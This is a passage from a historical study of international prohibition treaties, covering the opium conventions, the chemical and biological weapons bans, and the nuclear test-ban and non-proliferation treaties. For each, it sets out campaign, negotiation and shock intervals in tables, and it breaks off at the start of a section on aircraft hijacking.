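The treaties' effect on drug use is much harder to establish. Paoli and colleagues conclude that changing attitudes, especially among doctors, did more than policy to reduce it. Opiate addiction in the United States peaked in the 1890s at 4.6 people per thousand and was falling before the 1914 law. About one Javanese in 20 used opium in the 1880s but one in 600 by 1928, although the Dutch colonial government was still selling it. In Formosa (now Taiwan), the number of registered addicts fell from 170,000 in 1900 to under 25,000 thirty years later under a Japanese state monopoly.

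The fall in world opium production is weaker evidence for the treaties than it appears. Buxton reports that production fell from 41,624 tonnes in 1907 to an estimated 16,653 tonnes in 1934. She calls this a fall of 82 per cent, but her tonnages give 60 per cent. Chinese output alone fell by more than this between 1906 and 1911, before anyone had signed the Hague Convention. If production elsewhere held roughly steady, the world produced less opium in 1911 than it did in 1934, after two decades of treaty-making. The Transnational Institute's *Rewriting history* similarly accuses the UN of using China's exceptional output at the turn of the century to present the next hundred years as a success.

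China's new Communist government largely eliminated opium in the early 1950s through mass arrests, forced treatment and executions. Elsewhere, illegal markets stayed small until the late 1960s. Heroin use then rose sharply, first in the United States and later in Europe and parts of Asia, as countries around the world were adopting the Single Convention. The stricter rules did not prevent this growth, though Paoli and colleagues do not think they caused it.

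### The intervals

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, legal manufacturers only | Anti-opium societies, about 1870 | Legal output near medical demand, 1934–35 | About 65 years |
| Campaign, illegal trade | Anti-opium societies, about 1870 | Not reached | More than 150 years so far |
| Negotiation, Hague Convention | Conference opens, December 1911 | Signature, January 1912 | Under 8 weeks |
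| Negotiation, Single Convention | UN requests a draft, 1948 | Signature, March 1961 | About 13 years |
| Shock, peace-treaty clause only | Armistice, November 1918 | Treaty of Versailles, June 1919 | About 7 months |

Counting from the American initiative of 1906 would cut the first figure to about 29 years. Including the Shanghai meeting would lengthen the Hague negotiation from eight weeks to three years. The Hague Convention did not bind Germany, Britain and France until eight years after it was signed, so its signing date is a poor guide to when the main drug manufacturers had to obey it.

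On the scale in *Regulating Global Security*, the result is a weak prohibition regime, since criminal organisations continue the trade.

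## Chemical and biological weapons, 1899 to 1997

Chemical weapons belonged to governments, unlike the slave and drug trades, which were mostly private businesses that governments could police once they chose to. The first modern agreement to restrict poison gas was made in 1899, and a treaty banning its possession took effect 98 years later, in 1997. Governments took less than four years to agree to ban biological weapons, but the ban had no inspections, and the Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

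### The 1899 declaration and the gas war

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Nobody had yet used such weapons on a large scale, but the chemical industry was growing quickly and diplomats feared how armies might use its products. The declaration entered into force in September 1900, according to Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. The United States refused to accept it. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet by a Swedish peace research institute, links the refusal to the argument that more destructive weapons would shorten wars and so save lives.

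On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres in Belgium released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the enemy trenches. Germany said this was legal because it had fired no projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the declaration did forbid. By the end of the war they had released about 124,200 tonnes of chemical agents, which killed more than 90,000 soldiers, according to OPCW (2020), the organisation that now enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

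Under a second loophole, the declaration stopped binding the countries at war as soon as a country outside the agreement joined the fighting (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). It therefore lapsed in April 1917 at the latest, when the United States entered the war. Mustard gas, which caused a large share of the gas casualties, was first used that year.

### Why the Geneva Protocol banned only use

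Public anger about gas was strong after the First World War, but military advisers saw little point in a ban. In 1920 a commission of officers told the League of Nations that gas was cruel but, if used only against soldiers, no more so than some other weapons. The commission also thought limits on peacetime production would not prevent wartime use. In Washington in 1922, experts from five naval powers concluded that nobody could restrict the manufacture of gases that industry also needed. The American delegation overrode them, and the five governments signed a treaty that banned gas in war. The treaty never entered into force because France objected to its submarine rules.

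The question of a ban came up again in May 1925, at a conference in Geneva on the arms trade, when the American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed banning exports of poison gas. Zanders (2025) describes the debate in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, using the conference records. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they would lose their only source of gas while the producers kept theirs. Delegates also could not say which chemicals were weapons, since many had ordinary commercial uses. Soviet Russia, which did not attend, would not be bound by the ban. A military committee recommended leaving the matter to a later conference.

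Switzerland objected to the delay on 5 June, and Burton suggested making the Washington treaty's gas clause a separate agreement. A drafting committee had a text ready by 8 June. Poland then persuaded the others to add a ban on bacteriological warfare, and the delegates signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June, twelve days after Burton's suggestion.

Using existing wording saved time, as it had for the clause that put the Hague opium convention into the Treaty of Versailles. The protocol also left out everything contentious, banning the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but letting countries develop, make and store them. A ban on possession would have required the delegates to distinguish military from industrial chemicals, and their conference had no mandate to negotiate disarmament.

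The protocol bound its parties only towards one another. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others added reservations that freed them from it if an enemy used gas first. SIPRI describes the result as only a promise not to use the weapons first, with no way to investigate violations and no penalties. Zanders points out that the protocol also gave no protection to colonies or rebel groups.

The Geneva Protocol entered into force in February 1928 without the United States, which had proposed it. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Geneva Protocol*, lobbyists opposed the treaty so strongly that the Senate never voted on it in the 1920s. The United States did not ratify it until 1975, nearly fifty years after the proposal.

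### Price and the chemical weapons taboo

Italy was a party to the protocol but used gas against Ethiopia from 1935. Ethiopia had joined on 7 October that year, four days after the Italian invasion began. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China from 1937. The other powers made huge stocks in the Second World War and hardly used them. Kenyon, in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, attributes this mainly to fear of retaliation. Roosevelt and Hitler also disliked the idea of using gas first, and gas did not suit fast-moving armies.

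In *Norms and Deterrence*, political scientist Richard Price and his co-author Tannenwald argue that fear of retaliation alone cannot explain why armies held back from using gas, and that moral norms also mattered. Price also wrote a book about why gas carries a stigma that other terrible weapons escaped. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he traced the taboo more to history than to law. He said people grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas, and the longer armies went without using gas, the more unthinkable it seemed.

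It is hard to tell how much the taboo restrained governments, because fear of retaliation usually pushed them in the same direction. Fear seems to have been the stronger restraint, since Italy and Japan used gas against opponents who had little ability to retaliate with it, as Iraq later did against Iran. The taboo also did not stop governments from keeping the weapons. At the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union held about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 29,000.

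### A fast ban on biological weapons

Governments returned to the subject in the late 1960s, partly because the United States had used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The disarmament conference in Geneva put chemical weapons on its agenda in August 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately and offered a draft treaty in 1969. Many officials thought biological weapons had little military value. Experts had told the League of Nations much the same in 1924, arguing that an army could not control where an epidemic spread.

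President Nixon gave up American biological weapons on 25 November 1969, before any treaty required it, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971–72. The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons but changed its mind in 1971, and the two countries settled the final text between them. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress, reports that they removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

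Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975. It banned developing, making and keeping biological weapons and left the ban on use to the Geneva Protocol. Several countries regretted the lack of verification as soon as the talks closed, according to The Trench's *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group*. Kenyon recalls that most negotiators at the time thought a biological ban could do without verification.

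### The Soviet programme

About a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its work on biological weapons through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, an accident at a weapons facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed dozens of people. The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* recounts that President Boris Yeltsin admitted the cause to President George H. W. Bush in 1992.

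Estimates of the programme's size vary. The National Interest gives Biopreparat 50,000 staff. An estimate reported by FAS puts the workforce at more than 40,000, including 9,000 scientists, while a separate FAS profile gives 25,000 to 32,000 for the whole programme. When the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, he described an effort ten times larger than Western intelligence services had thought.

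It is also uncertain how close the weapons came to use. The FAS profile describes missile warheads with cooling systems to keep the germs alive. A 900-page history of the programme, discussed in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, found that no such system for the large SS-18 missile was ever finished or tested. The history could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to attack.

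The convention's speed had some value, because states probably would not have agreed to a treaty with inspections in 1971. The Soviet bloc rejected on-site inspection throughout the 1970s, and the Soviet Union could have built Biopreparat even without a treaty. The convention banned possession, and 170 states had joined it by 2014. It also obliged its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons.

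But the treaty did not visibly restrain the Soviet Union. The United States had already given up its weapons, so the most the convention could achieve was to end the Soviet programme, and it gave nobody the right to carry out inspections. Signing first and adding inspections later also worked badly. In 1994 the parties set up a group to write a verification agreement, which they hoped to finish by 2001, but the convention still had no verification mechanism in 2014. Western officials continue to doubt Russian compliance, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

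### What inspections added to the chemical talks

The Soviet Union and its allies offered a similar bargain on chemical weapons in 1972, with a draft adapted from the text of the biological treaty. Western governments did not accept it because they wanted inspections. If they had accepted, a chemical ban might have followed within a few years. The chemical treaty was signed 21 years after the biological one, which is a rough upper limit on the delay caused by insisting on inspections.

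Other causes accounted for much of that time. Relations between the superpowers worsened in the late 1970s, and their private talks on chemical weapons ended in 1980 without a joint draft. The talks did settle some basic points, including a ten-year period for destroying stocks. The Geneva conference set up a working group in March 1980 but did not authorise it to negotiate a treaty text until 1984.

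In March 1984 a UN report confirmed that mustard gas and nerve agents were being used in the Iran-Iraq War. The following month, Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, but it became the basis of the "rolling text", a draft that negotiators updated every year, with disputed passages in square brackets.

The negotiators had to agree on three kinds of inspection:

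| Type | What inspectors do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons sites | Check declared stocks and watch their destruction | The Soviet Union refused until February 1984 |
| Industry | Visit chemical plants to check what they make | Private owners feared losing trade secrets |
| Challenge | Visit any site that another party suspects, at short notice | Governments feared spying |

Challenge inspections caused the longest argument. Western governments had demanded tough inspections for years, and the Soviet bloc called them a cover for espionage. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal. American officials then began to worry about their own secrets, such as the newly revealed stealth aircraft. Britain held practice inspections at six highly sensitive sites to see whether it could admit inspectors without exposing unrelated work.

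In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed a more cautious inspection system, which some delegates saw as a retreat. The proposal came nearly four years after the Soviet concession, so the side that had wanted inspections most was largely responsible for this part of the delay. The final treaty lets the inspected country cover equipment, switch off computers and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter.

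The treaties' lengths give some idea of the extra work. Kenyon counts less than four pages for the Biological Weapons Convention and 103, including annexes, for the Chemical Weapons Convention. In its first two years, the new inspection body produced another 250 pages of decisions on how to apply the chemical treaty.

### From Halabja to the last stockpile

In March 1988 Iraqi forces killed thousands of civilians in a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. Iraq had belonged to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, but the protocol did not cover a government's attacks on its own people. Pictures of the dead built public support for a stronger ban. In January 1989, 149 countries met in Paris and called for negotiators to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention quickly, but the negotiators took more than three and a half years to do so.

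Policy changes by the two countries with the largest stocks did more to close the remaining gaps. On 1 June 1990 Bush, by then president, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. That meant destroying about seven-eighths of the Soviet stock and five-sixths of the American one. But each country still planned to keep 500 tonnes until a later conference decided whether to destroy those too, and the United States insisted on a right to retaliate with gas.

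In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied troops faced an Iraqi army that had recently used chemical weapons. In May 1991, after the war, Bush offered to give up both the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and the reserve stock. The conference adopted the treaty sixteen months later, on 3 September 1992. Halabja, the Gulf War and the end of the Cold War came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed to the treaty.

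Even then, the last arguments were about which countries would sit on the body supervising the treaty. The conference worked by consensus, so a few governments could hold up everyone else. On the final day of its 1992 session, delegates paused the proceedings to try once more to divide seats among the Asian countries. They failed, but still sent the text to the UN.

In January 1993, 130 countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris. It could enter into force only after 65 countries had ratified it and at least two years had passed, which gave officials time to recruit and train inspectors. Hungary became the 65th country to ratify in October 1996, and the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. The United States had ratified it four days earlier, and Russia ratified it that November.

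The convention gave countries ten years to destroy their weapons, or up to fifteen in exceptional cases. The United States took 26 years, destroying its last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. OPCW (2023) confirmed that all declared stockpiles had then been destroyed.

### How the start date changes the answer

Official histories differ on how long governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 12 years, apparently from the working group of 1980 to adoption in 1992. ADST, which collects American diplomats' memories, counts nearly 20. SIPRI counts from 1968, which gives 24. The table shows the years from each possible start to three possible ends.

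| Start | To signature, January 1993 | To entry into force, April 1997 | To the last declared stockpile, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, July 1899 | 93 | 98 | 124 |
| Gas attack at Ypres, April 1915 | 78 | 82 | 108 |
| Geneva Protocol, June 1925 | 68 | 72 | 98 |
| Geneva conference takes up the subject, August 1968 | 24 | 29 | 55 |
| Working group, March 1980 | 13 | 17 | 43 |
| American draft, April 1984 | 9 | 13 | 39 |
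| Halabja, March 1988 | 5 | 9 | 35 |
| American-Soviet accord, June 1990 | 3 | 7 | 33 |

The 1980 working group is the best start for the negotiation interval, because it was the conference's first formal group to deal only with chemical weapons. By the 1990 accord, diplomats had been revising a draft for six years and the superpowers had already accepted most of the inspections, so the interval of less than three years counted from the accord is too short.

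The choice of end date also changes how the two conventions compare. Governments signed the biological ban almost 21 years before the chemical one. But the chemical ban gave inspectors access to weapons sites in the United States and Russia within a year of entering into force, and the biological ban has never given them such access.

### Syria in 2013

Syria is the fastest case, though it extended an existing ban to one more country. Syria had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1968 but not the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 21 August 2013, during the Syrian civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, calls this the first major deadly chemical attack in an armed conflict in some 25 years, and notes that it provoked a foreign reaction that more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

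The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, pressed for a deal instead. Syria acceded to the convention on 14 September, 24 days after the attack. It agreed to apply the rules provisionally until they entered into force for it on 14 October, according to Fandom's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Ships had removed the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by late June 2014, nine months after Syria joined.

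Almost everything the deal needed already existed. The treaty was twenty years old, the inspectors were experienced, and the United States and Russia both knew how to destroy chemical agents. Only one government had to agree, and it faced a military threat, much as Brazil had in 1850.

Working this quickly meant relying on Syria's own list of its weapons, which inspectors later found was incomplete. The weapons on the list were removed within nine months, but the government kept the ability to use others. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that it used sarin again in April 2017, at the town of Khan Shaykhun.

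Soon after the Ghouta attack, Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack had strengthened the taboo on chemical weapons, because both sides denied using gas and other governments reacted with outrage. The outrage fits that view, but the denials are weaker evidence, since a government can deny using gas and keep using it, as Syria did.

### The intervals

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
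|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, chemical weapons | Hague declaration, 1899 | Last declared stockpile destroyed, 2023 | 124 years |
| Negotiation, Geneva Protocol | American proposal, May 1925 | Signature, June 1925 | About 6 weeks |
| Negotiation, biological convention | British draft, 1969 | Signature, April 1972 | About 3 years |
| Negotiation, chemical convention | Working group, March 1980 | Signature, January 1993 | About 13 years |
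| Shock, Geneva Protocol | Gas attack at Ypres, April 1915 | Signature, June 1925 | About 10 years |
| Shock, chemical convention | Halabja, March 1988 | Signature, January 1993 | About 5 years |
| Shock, Syria only | Ghouta attack, August 2013 | Accession, September 2013 | 24 days |

The campaign figure is the least certain, because governments led these efforts and no founding committee marks a clear start. Ending the count in 1997, when inspections began, would cut the figure to 98 years. No comparable figure is possible for biological weapons, because without inspections nobody can say when the Soviet programme, or whatever Russia kept of it, ended.

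## Nuclear testing and proliferation, 1946 to 1996

In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text of a nuclear test ban in eleven days, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war. The three countries had already argued about inspections for almost five years, and they reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. Governments adopted a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, but it is still not in force.

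### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons began within months of Hiroshima and had failed by early 1947. In December 1945 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for a UN commission on atomic energy, but insisted that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

An American advisory board then designed an international authority that would hold a worldwide monopoly on the materials and plants needed to make bombs. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the board relied less on inspecting national facilities than on putting them under the authority's control. Bernard Baruch, the chief American negotiator, presented the plan on 14 June 1946, after adding a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

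Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons, then discuss how to check compliance. The United States refused to give up its bombs before controls existed, because it was demobilising its army and feared Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and was building its own bomb as fast as it could.

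The commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the New York Herald Tribune, called the vote a historic agreement and described the veto as the only major point of difference. The Department of Energy's history says that neither side had ever shown any inclination to change its position. A Soviet diplomat had privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policy without outside control. The Department of Energy's account fits later events better, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The vote came only six and a half months after Baruch's speech, but it meant little without the consent of the Soviet Union, which mattered most.

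### Fallout and the halt of 1958

The campaign for a test ban grew out of an accident during Castle Bravo, a US hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion equal to about 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million. The fallout made about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One crew member died, and radiation very probably contributed.

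*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified American documents to trace what followed Castle Bravo. In May 1954 President Eisenhower complained to his advisers that "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He was interested in a pause in testing, but the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials argued that testing kept the United States ahead, and he was reluctant to overrule them. The three nuclear powers exploded 231 weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. Castle Bravo changed public opinion quickly, but governments took more than four years to change their policies.

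At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put pressure on the United States to do the same. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries rushed through a last round of tests before treaty talks opened in Geneva on 31 October.

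The resulting moratorium was informal and preceded any treaty. Three governments each promised to stop testing, with no agreed text to ratify and no inspectors. The moratorium took seven months to arrange after the Soviet announcement, and the three powers then held no full-scale tests for nearly three years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

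The halt in testing, which had been easy to start, was also easy to end. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed about two weeks later. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

### The dispute over inspections

The treaty talks stalled on underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders called this spying, with some reason, since Eisenhower saw inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

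A scientific mistake also made agreement harder. In January 1959 the American government announced that new data showed underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought, so a ban would need more inspections. The Soviet delegation refused to reopen the technical questions. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

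Even so, in the spring of 1960 the two sides agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests, with a moratorium on those. Their leaders were to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

The three countries had held 353 meetings in Geneva by January 1962, when the Soviet delegation walked out, according to a chronology by TIME. The table combines TIME's figures with those of Burr and Montford.

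| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Dropped the demand | None |

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were four or five inspections a year apart, and President Kennedy was privately willing to consider six inspections or even five. A full ban was further off than these numbers suggest, because the negotiators had also failed to agree on how inspectors would work. Any treaty also needed approval from two-thirds of the US Senate, where conservative Republicans had long demanded a system that nobody could cheat.

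### Eleven days in Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more eager for a test ban. But Khrushchev kept rejecting a ban that exempted underground tests until late the following spring, so the crisis cannot fully explain the agreement that followed. In June 1963 Kennedy called for easing the Cold War in a speech that Khrushchev praised as the best by any president since Roosevelt. The two leaders had also been exchanging secret messages with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and the three governments agreed to send senior negotiators to Moscow.

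China gave the superpowers another reason to agree. It was building a bomb, and Kennedy hoped that a treaty would put more pressure on it to stop. Khrushchev was openly quarrelling with China over who should lead world communism. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join the ban so that China would be isolated. Khrushchev ignored Harriman's hints about joint action against the Chinese programme, but both he and Kennedy thought the treaty would hurt China more than their own side.

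The negotiators settled the main question in one meeting, on 15 July. Khrushchev refused all inspections and withdrew his earlier offer of two or three, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, saw no point in arguing. They replied that their governments would have preferred a full ban but would accept one without inspections that covered the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans. The two sides spent the remaining days on the wording and on side issues, such as a Soviet proposal for a non-aggression pact, which the Western negotiators put off.

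| Date in 1963 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Talks open in Moscow |
| 25 July | Negotiators initial the text |
| 5 August | The three governments sign |
| 24 September | The US Senate approves the treaty by 80 votes to 19 |
| 10 October | The treaty enters into force |

The whole process took 87 days, which is very fast for a treaty between enemies. ADST (2016) attributes the speed of the Moscow talks to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States had proposed a ban limited to the same three environments, so the negotiators knew what such a treaty would contain and what each side disliked about it.

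Leaving out underground tests mattered at least as much. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Soviet government. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris across borders, where other countries can collect it. The exemption also made it easier to win support for the treaty in Washington. The US military chiefs, whose opposition could have defeated it in the Senate, supported it once the White House accepted their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. The treaty also needed ratification by only three governments.

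A similar deal might have been possible about four years earlier. In April 1959 Eisenhower offered to start with a ban on tests in the atmosphere up to a height of 50 kilometres, but Khrushchev turned it down because he wanted a full ban. The eventual deal was not a full ban either, and in the meantime the Soviet Union and the United States carried out some of their largest series of atmospheric tests.

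### What continued underground

The 1963 treaty let countries test underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed their borders, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Underground testing then increased. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons because it made such tests routine. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their underground tests below 150 kilotons, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that this limit was ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

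The treaty did much more for public health. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, which removed the largest source of new fallout. France and China never signed. France held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, fourteen months after the signing, and held another 22 atmospheric tests up to 1980.

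The treaty's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons is less certain. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty slowed the spread by making tests much more expensive. That is plausible for countries that joined, since they could test only underground. It did not slow China, the country Kennedy was most worried about.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed rival drafts in 1965, and governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries had ratified it.

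The treaty required the five recognised nuclear powers only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Other members had to give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This imbalance helps explain why the superpowers could agree on the treaty during the Vietnam War. Two of the five nuclear powers, China and France, did not join until 1992.

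After the treaty entered into force, each non-nuclear country still had to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA before inspectors got the access that the treaty promised. Original members had about two years to do this and later ones had 18 months from the start of negotiations, but many took longer. The agreement covering West Germany, Italy and the other non-nuclear members of the European Community took effect only in February 1977.

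North Korea shows the harm such a delay can do. It joined the treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992, nearly five years late. Inspectors soon found that its account of the plutonium it had made did not match their measurements. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

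Governments resumed work on a full test ban after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia had already stopped testing. The UN unanimously requested a treaty in November 1993, and talks began in January 1994 (Hall, *30 years later*, 2026). The talks sped up in 1995 after governments extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, although China and France strained them by announcing that they needed more tests before a ban.

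The talks took place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, under the same consensus rule as the chemical weapons talks. India blocked the finished text, and the talks ended without agreement on 9 August 1996. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, and the Assembly adopted it a month later, on 10 September.

But the treaty gave 44 countries a veto over its entry into force. All of them took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, and all must ratify the treaty before it can bind anyone, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. CTBTO (2026), the body preparing to enforce the treaty, lists nine whose ratification is missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification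 in 2023.

By July 2026, 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, nearly three times the 65 ratifications that brought the Chemical Weapons Convention into force. A similar rule would have put the test ban into force long ago, but it would not have bound the United States or China, which have never ratified it. The negotiators insisted on a treaty that would bind every important country from its first day, and it has still not entered into force.

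Governments have mostly obeyed the treaty anyway. The CTBTO counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the five decades before 1996, and tests on ten occasions since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea is the only country to have tested this century, most recently in 2017. The current halt has lasted far longer than the one that began in 1958, and it is much better monitored. More than 90 per cent of the 337 planned monitoring facilities are running, and the network detected every test that North Korea declared.

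That restraint is now weaker than it has been for decades. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The monitoring data are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), and nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force, which it still was not in October 2026.

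### The intervals

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, atmospheric tests by the three powers | Protests over Castle Bravo, 1954 | Treaty in force, October 1963 | About 9 years |
| Campaign, all tests | Protests over Castle Bravo, 1954 | Not reached | 72 years so far |
| Negotiation, 1963 treaty | Geneva talks, October 1958 | Signature, August 1963 | Nearly 5 years |
| Negotiation, Moscow talks only | 15 July 1963 | Signature, 5 August 1963 | 3 weeks |
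| Negotiation, Non-Proliferation Treaty | First drafts, August 1965 | Signature, July 1968 | About 3 years |
| Negotiation, 1996 treaty | Geneva talks, January 1994 | Adoption, September 1996 | 2 years 8 months |
| Shock, Castle Bravo | Test, March 1954 | Signature, August 1963 | More than 9 years |
| Shock, Cuban missile crisis | October 1962 | Signature, August 1963 | About 9 months |

The Baruch Plan has no row in the table because it produced no agreement. The 1958 moratorium has none because nobody signed or adopted anything, although it stopped the three powers' tests sooner than any treaty did. Counting the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the Irish resolution of 1961 would lengthen it to about six and a half years.

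## Aircraft hijacking and terrorist finance, 1968 to 2004

Governments signed a treaty against aircraft hijacking in December 1970, 101 days after Palestinian militants began seizing airliners and flying them to a desert airstrip in Jordan. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every country to outlaw the funding of terrorism. These are the strongest candidates for bans formed within months, although in both cases diplomats had already written much of the text.

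### The Tokyo Convention and the hijacking wave

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, began studying crime on aircraft in 1950. Its work led to the Tokyo Convention of 1963, which confirmed that the country where an aircraft is registered may try crimes committed on board. After several hijackings to Cuba in 1961, the United States persuaded the negotiators to add a duty to return hijacked aircraft and let passengers continue their journey. But the convention did not require countries to punish hijackers. According to *Aircraft Hijacking* (Volpe and Stewart, 1970), it entered into force only in December 1969, after the United States ratified it. John Volpe was the US transportation secretary, and John Stewart was a government aviation lawyer who took part in the later talks.

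By then hijacking was common. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) found in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* that no year before 1968 had more than ten hijacking attempts worldwide, and that 1968 had 35. The American figures below come from the Federal Aviation Administration's *Hijacking Statistics* (1975) and include failed attempts. The foreign figures come from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Figure 3 Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011), which starts in 1970.

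| Year | US airliners | Foreign airliners | Changes in law and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 0 | – | |
| 1968 | 17 | – | ICAO's assembly asks for new measures (September) |
| 1969 | 40 | – | Tokyo Convention enters into force (December) |
| 1970 | 25 | 49 | Cuba makes hijacking a crime (October); governments sign the Hague Convention (December) |
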